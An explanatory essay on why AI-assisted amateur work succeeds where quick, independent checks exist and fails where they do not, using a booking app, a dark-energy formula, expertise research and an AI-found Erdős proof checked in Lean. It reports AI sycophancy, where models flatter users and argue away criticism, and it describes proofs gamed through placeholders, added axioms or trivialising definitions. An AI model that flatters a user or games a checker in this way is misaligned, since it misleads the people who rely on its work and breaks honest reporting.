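# Why AI-assisted amateur work fails differently in domains without quick ground-truth feedback

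## Errors that show themselves and errors that do not

AI-assisted amateur work is work that people do with an AI model in a field where they lack the training or track record to judge the result themselves. This has little to do with general ability, so a surgeon who builds an app is an amateur at software. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write prose, calculate and produce computer code. It can work in a chat or run on its own for hours. A shop owner can use one to build software, and a retired person can use one to write a physics paper whose equations look right.

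AI-assisted work can produce valuable results. In November 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer checked the roughly 17 million lines of proof code, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) ("Mathematics has fallen to AI; how long can physics hold out?"). AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In physics, Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average of under three dollars each, and found mistakes in several of the physicists' own answers. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the mistaken answers, conceded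 the error and now runs one old paper a day through the model. An amateur with the same 50 solutions could not have picked out the wrong one.

Telling true claims from false ones takes a check, which is any procedure whose outcome depends on whether a claim is true. Ground truth is what is actually the case, whatever the person or the AI model says about it. Checks include a test run of a program, a proof checker (software that verifies every step of a formal proof), an experiment, and a critic who knows the field. Asking a model whether it is sure counts as a check only to the extent that its reply would be different if the claim were false. Mathematics has the proof checker, but according to 虎嗅网, no such machine standard exists for deep questions in physics, such as quantum gravity.

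### A booking app and a theory of dark energy

The first of two invented examples is a hair salon owner who has never written code and asks a model for an app in which customers book their own appointments. The model's code refuses a new booking only if another starts at the same time, when it should refuse any booking that overlaps an existing one. Testing the app that evening, the owner books a two-hour colouring at ten and a haircut with the same stylist at eleven, and the calendar shows two customers in one chair. She doesn't know which line of code is at fault, and she doesn't need to. She tells the model what happened, it rewrites the comparison, and when she repeats the two bookings, the app refuses the second. She could catch the error because nothing the model had said about its code affected what appeared on the screen, and because the error appeared as a scheduling conflict, which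 she knows how to recognise from running a salon.

The other is a retired land surveyor with a theory of dark energy, the name physicists give to whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up. The simplest quantum estimate of the energy in empty space overshoots the observed amount by a factor of around 10¹²⁰. The surveyor suspects that the true amount depends on the size of the universe, and with a model's help he arrives at a formula:

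ρ = 3kM²H²

Here ρ is the density of dark energy, M is the Planck mass (a mass that combines the constants of gravity and quantum theory), H is the expansion rate of the universe, and k is a number he can choose. With k at about 0.7, the formula gives the density astronomers measure. The idea is worth considering. Physicists have written papers on the same coincidence, and one, *Dark energy from vacuum entanglement* (2007), treats it as well known.

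The surveyor goes wrong when he concludes that he has explained dark energy. The Friedmann equation, the basic equation of cosmology, sets the total density of the universe equal to 3M²H². His formula therefore makes dark energy a constant fraction k of the total, and matter the rest. When the universe doubles in size, matter thins out to an eighth of its density, so dark energy must do the same to keep the fractions constant. Physicists describe this thinning with w, the ratio of pressure to energy density. Density is proportional to the size of the universe raised to the power −3(1+w), so anything that thins out like matter has w = 0. Dark energy can speed up the expansion only if its w is below −1/3, so the expansion of the surveyor's universe would slow down. Physicists introduced dark energy to explain why the expansion is speeding up. In *Entropy Bounds and Dark Energy* (2004), Hsu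 objected that reasoning of this type gives the right amount of dark energy but the wrong w.

The surveyor sees no sign of his error that evening. No program crashes, the formula gives a correct number, and the derivation reads well. This is a silent error, meaning one that produces no signal its author would notice. Whether an error is silent depends on the author, since a cosmologist would ask about w within minutes. A current AI model could do the calculation at once, but the surveyor does not know to ask for it. The model may also raise the problem unasked, but if he replies that he must have picked the wrong measure of size, a capable model will help him look for another. Meanwhile his confidence grows, because a fluent writing partner has spent weeks making his theory more coherent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, describes how people's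 confidence often depends on whether their information is coherent, and much less on how good it is.

### Four properties of a check

Checks differ in four ways that matter for these two people: speed, clarity, independence and coverage. Speed is how soon the result comes, and clarity is how unambiguous it is. Independence is whether the result is free of influence from the user and the AI that helped, and coverage is how much of the claim the check tests. Speed and clarity come from research on expertise. Kahneman and Klein hold that skill requires feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal", in a field regular enough that there is something to learn (environmental validity). Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, ask for "immediate, accurate feedback". They describe how people become skilled through long experience, but people need much the same conditions to discover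 a single error. Independence and coverage are added here to compare AI-assisted work; Kahneman and Klein list neither.

The salon owner's check takes a minute, and two names in one slot are clearly a mistake. The surveyor may wait years for new telescope data and then misread them. His formula makes the density of dark energy change over time. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports evidence that dark energy changes, at up to 4.2 sigma (standard deviations) for one combination of galaxy, supernova and background-radiation data, but also reports an analysis that finds no such evidence. Neither result confirms his formula, which fixes w at 0, far from what either side of the dispute proposes. An amateur who doesn't know enough to see this can easily take the evidence for change as confirmation.

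Even the objection about w has possible answers. Hsu considered that the quantity in the formula might be dark matter, with dark energy coming from somewhere else. The 2007 paper identified dark energy with the energy of quantum entanglement and obtained a present-day w of about −0.93, which fitted the data of the time. The surveyor can see that such answers exist but, unlike a physicist, cannot judge whether they are reasonable.

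The two cases also differ in how independent their feedback is of the AI model. The salon's calendar shows what the program does, whatever the model says about it, though the owner would lose some of that independence if she let the model run the tests and read only its summary. The surveyor relies mainly on the model that helped him write his theory to tell him whether it is right. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post, describes the typical case as a long conversation in which a model confirms that someone with no published research in the area has made an important discovery. The post recommends giving the work to a fresh model without presenting it as one's own, and warns against taking the criticism back to the first model, which will probably argue it away. The fresh model may start to do the same in a long discussion,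 once the user's messages have revealed what they hope to hear. The post adds that an AI's involvement is not in itself a reason to dismiss an idea.

The reason for this advice is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from hallucination, in which a model produces statements with no basis in reality, and from human flattery, which has a motive. One source of sycophancy is training on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second program learns to predict those preferences as a score, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the people lean towards answers that agree with the user, the score will favour agreement and the training will make it more common. *How RLHF Amplifies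 Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves under what conditions this happens and measures how often they hold. The researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and had publicly available scoring programs rate them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the launch.

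Approval is probably not the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three small open models. They found most of it in place before the preference stage, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons. Some of the earlier training examples came from commercial models that had gone through preference training, so approval may still have contributed through those examples. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models. They found that models already defer to a claim in the question after the first stage, when they have only learned to predict text, while the tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objects arises mostly in later training. The surveyor meets both behaviours, since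 he states his theory at the outset and objects when the model doubts it.

He also meets them alone. Flattery between people often has witnesses who may object or laugh, as Du and colleagues observe, while a conversation with a chatbot rarely has any. An independent check on the theory would have to come from a person. *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong*, by the former physicist who blogs as 4gravitons (2026), explains that only a short list of specialists can evaluate any given idea in physics. Anyone who reads the papers in the field knows who they are, so a letter to the wrong physicist suggests that its author cannot evaluate the work either. If the surveyor writes to a few well-known physicists and hears nothing, his theory has not been checked, because they would have ignored a correct theory from a stranger just as readily.

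The salon owner's feedback does not cover every error. Suppose that each customer's confirmation page has a web address ending in a number, and that anyone who changes 212 to 213 sees the next customer's name and telephone number. Every booking still works, so she could run the app for a year without noticing, and this error is as hard to notice as the surveyor's. The surveyor's formula gives the same density of dark energy that astronomers have measured. This looks like a quick, clear test that does not depend on the AI model's opinion, but the figures would have agreed whatever dark energy turned out to be. The Friedmann equation already makes the total density 3M²H², dark energy accounts for about 70 percent of that total, and setting k to 0.7 merely writes the measured share into the formula.

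## When experience teaches: environmental validity and feedback

The surveyor trusted the match between his formula and the astronomers' figure partly because such matches had served him well at work. To survey the boundary of a field, he measures one side at a time until he is back at the peg where he started. If his calculations put the last point half a metre from that peg, he has made a mistake, and he knows it the same afternoon. After forty years of this, he feels he is right when figures agree, and in surveying he usually is. In cosmology he got the same feeling, but his own choice of k had guaranteed the agreement.

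Kahneman and Klein gave the best-known account of when such feelings deserve trust. Klein had studied fire commanders, who rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire in front of them, thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out and gave the order, and they were usually right. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt certain, a feeling he called the illusion of validity. The two expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

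### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses had been using by asking them about particular cases. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

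Recognition of this kind is reliable only if the environment is valid, meaning that its cues regularly go with what happens next, and the person has had long practice, with good feedback, in which to learn those cues. Kahneman and Klein count firefighting and medicine as environments of fairly high validity, because a building about to collapse probably gives early signs of it, as does an infant about to fall ill. They put validity close to zero for predicting the future prices of individual shares and for long-term political forecasts. If public information could predict that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. For politics, they cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated specialists made long-term forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They also argue that the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody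 could have predicted, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

Outcomes in a high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Poker is such an environment because the visible cards and the other players' bets carry information about who will win, so someone who learns to read them wins more over a year. But a player who bets everything with four chances in five of winning has bet well and will still lose about one such hand in five. Because the regularity is statistical, it takes many hands to show.

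Confidence cannot replace these two conditions, because people cannot tell where a hunch came from. A hunch based on experience of hundreds of fires feels the same as one based on a vague resemblance. People also often answer an easier question than the one they were asked, without noticing. When told that a student called Julie could read fluently at four and asked to guess her final university grades, most people think of grades about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. Similarly, an amateur who wonders whether a derivation is correct can easily judge instead whether it looks like the derivations in textbooks, and a language model produces text that does. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an opinion, including one's own, by the validity of the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

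By that standard, expertise depends more on the task than on the person. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had studied experts in fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. In the evidence he reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians and insurance analysts performed well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The successful groups tended to work on predictable, recurring problems, with good feedback and a subject matter that did not change while they studied it.

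Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly, and Kahneman and Klein believe that most expertise is uneven in this way. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can learn to say what a company is worth but not whether its share price will rise, though clients may mistake one skill for the other. Physics belongs among the successes because physicists spend years working on problems with known answers. A land surveyor with a theory of dark energy is working in a field known for real expertise but lacks the practice that produces it.

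### How bad judgement can earn good results

Feedback can also be plentiful and teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments kind when feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the judgement that produced it, and wicked when it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) repeats his standard example of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid before any clear symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues to make his diagnosis, and the patients he picked out did fall ill, because his unwashed hands were giving them the disease.

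More often the problem is that people see only some of the outcomes. *Confidence in judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) formally models how this keeps confidence high. Suppose a manager has 100 applicants, of whom 60 could do the job well, and hires 20. His interviews are no better than picking at random, so on average 12 of his 20 hires will be good. The company gives every new employee a mentor, and the mentors turn half of the eight weak hires into good ones. The manager now sees 16 successes out of 20 and concludes that he is good at choosing people. The 80 applicants he rejected would have done equally well, but he never sees them work.

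The manager's success rate would hardly change if his interviews were worse than chance. If he picked only ten suitable people, the mentors would help five of the other ten succeed, and he would still see 15 successes. Another manager might have no mentors and only ten suitable people among her 100 applicants. If she is an excellent judge and gets eight of those ten into her 20 hires, she does four times better than chance. Her success rate is still only 40 percent, half what the first manager would get by drawing names from a hat, and she may well lose faith in her judgement.

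What these managers see depends on their skill, but also on how many applicants are suitable, what share they hire, and what happens to people after they are hired. Einhorn and Hogarth combined such quantities with different levels of skill and found that overconfidence in poor judgement could arise and persist under a wide range of conditions. The cure is to look at the missing cases, which requires giving something up. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) describes a waiter who believes he can spot generous customers and gives them better service, which earns him better tips. To test this belief, he would have to serve some of them badly and risk losing the tips.

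Hogarth and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the setting in which people learn and the setting in which they apply what they have learned. If the two differ only by chance, more experience helps because the differences average out. If something has systematically removed or altered cases, more experience of the same kind may only make people more confident. The surveyor learned from boundary measurement, where a false figure shows up as a gap, and applied what he learned to cosmology with an adjustable constant, where it does not. Decades of good feedback had taught him to trust a match, which left him more exposed to error than a beginner who had not learned to do so. An amateur can also create the mismatch himself by having a model attempt a derivation ten times and keeping the attempt that reaches the number he hoped for.

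### Rain forecasts and pneumonia

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When well-calibrated people are 90 percent sure, they are right about 90 percent of the time. Most people are not well calibrated, and Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90 percent sure are typically right only about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. In a 1977 study that Larrick and Feiler cite, it rained 90 percent of the time when meteorologists had forecast a 90 percent chance of rain. Forecasters make such a prediction every working day and know within 24 hours whether it rained.

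Physicians judging pneumonia are the usual contrast. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, quoting the book *Risk Intelligence*, reports that when doctors estimated a 90 percent chance of pneumonia, only about 15 percent of the patients had it. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* gives 88 percent and 20 percent, probably for the same research, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a reprint of work from around 1980, confirm that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia. They also found, though the retellings omit it, that the physicians were sensitive to which symptoms were better evidence and could tell likelier cases from less likely ones, even though their estimates were far too high.

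The same gap that misled the hiring manager may be part of the explanation. In *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981) concluded that incomplete feedback may sustain inefficient habits of ordering chest X-rays. A physician who orders X-rays only for the patients who seem to need one learns little about the others. But the comparison with forecasters does not isolate feedback as the cause. Pneumonia was much rarer in the clinic than the doctors' estimates implied, and a doctor may lean towards a high estimate because a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary X-ray.

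Experiments give more direct evidence that feedback improves calibration, at least on the task being trained. Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000) found that feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980) also found that training improved calibration, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. So the surveyor's well-founded confidence about boundaries would be a poor reason to trust his confidence about the universe.

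### Training a judge and catching an error

All of this research concerns people who make the same kind of judgement many times. The surveyor has only one theory of dark energy, so he has not had the chance to learn what a bad one looks like by having earlier theories judged. On Kahneman and Klein's account, his sense that the theory is right is therefore almost no evidence that it is, and the same is true of the salon owner's sense that her code is right. Their account does not explain why her error came to light and his did not, since neither the surveyor nor the salon owner has skilled intuition.

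Feedback can train judgement over many trials, and it can expose an error on a single occasion. Seeing two customers booked into one chair was enough to show the salon owner that the rule for accepting bookings was wrong. It did not make her a programmer, and she might overlook a similar fault in the next app. A weather forecaster's feedback, by contrast, is excellent for training but nearly useless for catching one bad forecast. If she gives a 90 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, her forecast may still have been sound, because one such day in ten should be dry. If it rains on only 700 of 1,000 such days, she knows that she has been too confident and can adjust.

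The two jobs also have different requirements. Training needs an environment with regularities and enough trials, with feedback, to learn them. Filtering needs only one result that would probably have been different if the claim were false. It works even where nobody could become skilled. Someone who predicts that a roulette ball will land on red finds out within a minute whether it does. For an amateur with a single claim, then, the useful question is whether the domain supplies a filter. Kind environments are defined by what people can learn in them, and they do not always supply one.

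### The argument from missing filters

Put together, these points suggest an argument about why AI-assisted amateurs fare differently in different fields:

1. Where a check filters out false claims, an amateur can succeed without skill.
2. Where no check does so, only skill can filter them out.
3. The amateur lacks that skill.
4. The AI model may not supply it.

If all four hold, an amateur's false claims will tend to survive in fields without a filter. Each of them needs some repair.

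People can often recognise an answer that they could not have found. Few can name the word that goes with dive, light and rocket, but everyone who hears "sky" accepts it. An amateur with a model and a good check is in a similar position, because the model can supply answers and the amateur can use the check to reject wrong ones. But people leave good checks unused. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at once that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so a single addition is enough to expose the error. The correct answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton get it wrong, and up to 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones. These students could all add, but they got it wrong because it did not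 occur to them to check their answer.

Some people keep a belief even after a check contradicts it. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, showed people two case studies suggesting either that a taste for risk makes someone a better firefighter or that it makes them a worse one. People often kept the belief after learning that the cases, their only evidence, were fictitious, and the results suggested that explaining the supposed link helped to preserve it. A language model can supply such an explanation in seconds for almost any claim. Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem, since many scientists also resist contrary evidence, according to Hogarth (2006), in *On ignoring scientific evidence*.

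Checks also miss errors that nobody thinks to test for. Knowing to try two overlapping bookings, or to change the number in a web address, is itself a skill. Everyday use is a weak substitute for that skill because people who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022, *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*). A year of smooth bookings makes the owner more confident that the system has no faults, even of the kind that seldom show. An amateur can therefore succeed without skill where the check covers the claim and the amateur both runs it and believes the result. This is narrower than the original premise but still includes a great deal of useful work.

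Half a century of research suggests that when a result can't be checked, a simple formula can sometimes replace expert skill, but building one requires many similar cases and a reliable record of how each turned out. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts would often do better to hand their cases to such a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat the professionals in 63, tied in 65 and lost in eight. Researchers have the necessary records for psychiatric patients and for loans, but they have no large set of earlier quantum gravity theories marked true or false.

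A more serious difficulty is that people can borrow skill. Larrick and Feiler give the example of poisonous mushrooms, which people can learn to recognize without eating them. A community learns things that its members could not safely or quickly learn alone, then passes them on in textbooks and training. The surveyor could have borrowed the rule about w that his formula breaks, since it is in any cosmology textbook. He needed to know that the rule existed and applied to his case, but he didn't need a physicist's intuition. So somebody must have the skill that filtering requires, but it need not be the amateur, provided that the amateur can find that skill elsewhere.

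In some fields, even experts lack skill that an amateur could draw on. Tetlock's specialists had studied politics for years and still could not make better long-term forecasts than newspaper readers. An amateur who uses an AI model to predict the balance of power in 2060 is at little disadvantage, because professionals have no reliable way to spot bad predictions either. The argument is strongest in fields such as theoretical physics, where specialists can see mistakes that amateurs miss.

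An amateur by definition lacks the skill to judge the result as a whole, but may be able to judge part of it. The salon owner could not judge the code but was an expert on double bookings, which was the only expertise the test required. The pneumonia study suggests another kind of partial skill, since the physicians could rank their patients but misjudged the probabilities. An amateur might likewise be fairly good at telling which of two ideas is better but very bad at telling whether either is true. Partial skill helps if people know its limits. Kahneman and Klein observe that engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and face consequences for their errors, tend to refuse questions outside their competence, whereas non-experts "certainly do not know when they don't know".

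The premise about the AI model is now the most out of date. In the physics test Kagan-Kans describes, an amateur with no skill who believed every answer GPT-6 Astra gave would have been right 98 percent of the time. For well-posed problems of that size, current models supply the skill an amateur lacks, and an amateur who distrusted them on principle would be worse off.

The rest of the premise concerns how amateurs use this ability and on which questions. The problems in the test came from physicists who knew what a good question looked like, and each had an answer that someone could score. The surveyor, by contrast, brought a conclusion and asked for help developing it. Kahneman and Klein advise judging an expert by whether the subject is regular enough to learn and whether the expert has had the chance to learn it from results, and this advice also applies to a model. GPT-6 Astra's record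 is good evidence about problems like those in the test, but weaker evidence about a new theory of gravity, because nobody can yet score the answers to such questions and work out the model's success rate. The record also doesn't settle whether someone who works with a model for a year gets better at noticing its errors, which studies of learning would have to test.

### Regularity without an answer

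Research on expertise usually treats validity and feedback together, because a learner needs both. Larrick and Feiler describe them as separate limits, and the distinction matters a lot for single claims. Share prices provide excellent feedback but have almost no validity. Anyone who predicts that a share will rise this month knows by the last day whether they were right, but a correct prediction is little evidence of skill. If 1,000 people toss a coin each month to predict whether a share will rise or fall, about 31 of them will have been right every time after five months. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who get lucky in this way are prone to an illusion of skill, and say finance has many examples. Someone who used an AI model to make the five predictions would also have a chat history with plausible reasons for each one.

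In fundamental physics the situation is reversed. Environmental validity is very high because nature is regular and the same equations hold in every laboratory, so luck probably has little to do with whether a theory of quantum gravity is close to the truth. But the effects that would distinguish one such theory from another are expected mainly near the Planck energy, which is roughly a million billion times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator, and far beyond the reach of any planned machine. A person could therefore work on these theories for forty years without seeing a prediction fail.

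Physicists face this limit too. They acquired their intuitions at energies that accelerators can reach, and those intuitions may mislead them at far higher energies, which is a mismatch of settings in Hogarth's sense. But they can partly check theories of quantum gravity without new experiments, because any such theory must match existing measurements of falling bodies, planetary orbits and the bending of starlight by the sun. Someone who knows how to take a theory from the Planck energy down to the orbit of Mercury can rule out many wrong theories on paper within an afternoon.

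## Results that can be checked without understanding them: proofs and ciphers

In mathematics and codebreaking, an amateur can sometimes learn that an answer is right without being able to follow it, because a computer can verify a proof and because decrypting a message with the wrong key usually produces gibberish. By contrast, it takes a physicist to rule out a theory of gravity on paper.

### Liam Price and Erdős problem 1196

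On Monday 13 April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old from southwest England who had not been to university, gave an open mathematics problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem came from a website that collects more than 1,000 questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Price sometimes gave the model questions from the site to see what it would produce, and he knew nothing of this one's history. About 80 minutes after he entered a single prompt, he had "what looked like a right solution", he told Scientific American for *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

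The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set 4, 6, 9 is primitive, while 3, 6, 10 is not, because 3 divides 6. Give each member a the score 1/(a log a), using the natural logarithm, and add up the scores. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least x, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to nothing as x grows. The best earlier bound, by the Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman, was about 1.399. The model's proof gives

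Σ 1/(a log a) ≤ 1 + C/log x

where C is a fixed number, and so settles the conjecture.

The proof works by dividing numbers at random. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which Price co-authored, explains it with chains that start at a large number and keep dividing until they reach 1. From 12, a chain moves to 6 with probability log 2/log 12, to 3 with the same probability, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12. These add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Each number in a chain divides all the earlier ones, so a chain can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. The chances that it hits each member therefore add up to at most 1. The remaining step is to set up the chains so that they hit each number n with a probability close to 1/(n log n), which makes the sum of the chances nearly equal to the sum of the scores.

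Price could not judge any of this. He sent the output to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge with whom he had worked on other Erdős problems, and Barreto saw that it was unusual and alerted specialists. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said that an expert had to sift through it to understand what it was trying to say. He and Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened it. Barreto also had software from the company Math Inc. translate the proof into the language of the proof checker Lean, according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*

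Tao wondered whether the success was partly luck. In the forum below Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, he pointed out that people had run thousands of copies of such models on Erdős problems and reported mostly the successes, and he asked for repeat runs. The research company Arb Research supplied ten, made without internet search. From a quick reading, Tao found that eight claimed a proof and the other two rated the conjecture plausible. Several routes led to the answer, and earlier mathematicians seem to have chosen a poor first step, so the problem was well within the model's reach. Price had no way to know that on the Monday afternoon, but he didn't need to, because others could check the one proof he had.

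### What Lean checks

To use Lean, someone writes the theorem as a precise formal statement and then writes the proof as code. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the code. Asking a model to review a proof in ordinary language is a much weaker check. Price and Barreto also did this routinely, sending each proposed solution back to ChatGPT until it reported no more errors, but Castelvecchi notes that models miss many errors and report some that do not exist.

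A Lean file that runs does not necessarily prove the intended theorem. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, and the file still runs, with a warning. A person or an AI can also add the desired result as an axiom, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested AI models on 68 open conjectures and closed these loopholes with a public program called Comparator. It checks the submitted theorem against a trusted copy of the statement, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof through the kernel.

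Comparator needs that trusted copy because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone trying to prove a theorem about primes accidentally restricts it to even primes greater than 2. No such primes exist, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about them.

Erdős problem 741 went wrong in a less obvious way. It concerns the density of sets of numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that a set contains. For the even numbers, the share is a half. For the numbers that begin with the digit 1, the share never settles, because they make up one ninth of the numbers up to 999, about five ninths of those up to 1,999, and one ninth again by 9,999. This set has a lower density of one ninth and an upper density of five ninths, but no exact density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system working on the first part of the problem disproved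 the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open. Both formal proofs are correct, but they give opposite answers, and an amateur with either one might announce that the problem was solved. The system settled at least one formal statement for each of seven problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved.

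Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In autumn 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, Tao and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, then established that the model had found solutions already in print. Those proofs were sound and would have passed any proof checker. Finding an old solution to a problem believed to be open is useful, but it is different from solving the problem, and correcting the mistake took people who knew the literature. A single earlier paper is enough to disprove a claim of novelty, while a search that finds none only makes the claim more likely.

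Experts disagree about how much Price's theorem matters, which checking the proof cannot settle. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result "reasonably interesting", more than he would say for most earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Tao said it was too early to judge its long-term significance. One early sign in its favour is that Alexeev and colleagues used the method to prove a second conjecture, from 1966, and to give a shorter proof of a third, which Lichtman had settled in his doctoral thesis.

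Lean's library is incomplete, but the gaps are shrinking quickly. In May 2026 Castelvecchi described the automatic certification of Price's proof as a rare case, because the library did not yet contain the definitions that most research needs. By November Lean had checked even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Amateurs may still have a sound argument that their model can't translate into Lean, because the argument relies on published theorems that nobody has yet added to the library.

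### One correct proof among 600

A perfect checker is most valuable when most attempts fail. Before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, someone at Anthropic had an internal version of Claude attempt it about 600 times. According to 4gravitons' *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*, none of the attempts proved the hypothesis, but one proved that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent.

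Take a simplified case in which 600 attempts contain one correct proof and 599 wrong ones that look equally good. A perfect checker rejects the 599 and leaves the correct proof. Now suppose that a careful reviewer does the job instead, and that this reviewer always passes a correct proof and passes only 5 percent of wrong ones. Five percent of 599 is about 30, so the reviewer passes 31 proofs, of which one is correct. Anyone who picks a proof from the approved pile has about a 3 percent chance of holding the right one, although the reviewer judged about 95 percent of all the attempts correctly. In general, if the reviewer passes a share f of wrong proofs, the chance that an approved proof is right is

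1/(1 + 599f)

To make it an even bet, f would have to fall to about one in 600.

More reviewers help if their mistakes are independent. A second one who also passes 5 percent of wrong proofs would cut the 30 false ones to about 1.5, and a third would usually leave none. But if the second reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may well pass the same wrong proofs as the first. Repeating the review until the proof is approved lets more errors through. If each new version of a proof that can't be fixed has a 5 percent chance of approval, the chance that at least one version has passed after 14 rounds is slightly above half. This is the pessimistic case, since real revisions sometimes repair a proof, but approval after many rounds is still weaker evidence than approval at the first attempt.

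If 600 amateurs instead make one attempt each, 31 of them will have a proof that a good reviewer has passed, and 30 of those proofs will be wrong. None of them did anything careless, but none can see the other 599 attempts, and without knowing about those they can't work out how little the approval means.

Hidden failures do much less damage when there is a perfect checker. GPT-6 Astra proved or disproved only two of the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Its other 66 attempts ran until the budget was gone and produced no verified proof, which cost money but misled nobody. The unreported failures that worried Tao make it hard to know how often models succeed, but they are no reason to doubt a proof that Lean has accepted.

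The exception is when the model writes the statement as well as the proof. If three of the 600 attempts contain a slip that makes the theorem trivial, those three will pass along with the correct one, and three of the four accepted files will be worthless. A search that rewards accepted proofs will favour such slips, since they make a proof easier to find. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed every statement before testing began. They took 50 of the 68 from a public library of formal conjectures, and Bloom read each of the other 18, which a machine had written. Anyone who works on a listed Erdős problem can get similar help, since a mathematician posed the question, other people have often formalised it, and specialists follow the forum. An amateur who invents a conjecture must supply the formal statement too, and may not be able to judge whether it matches the conjecture.

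### How much text a cipher needs

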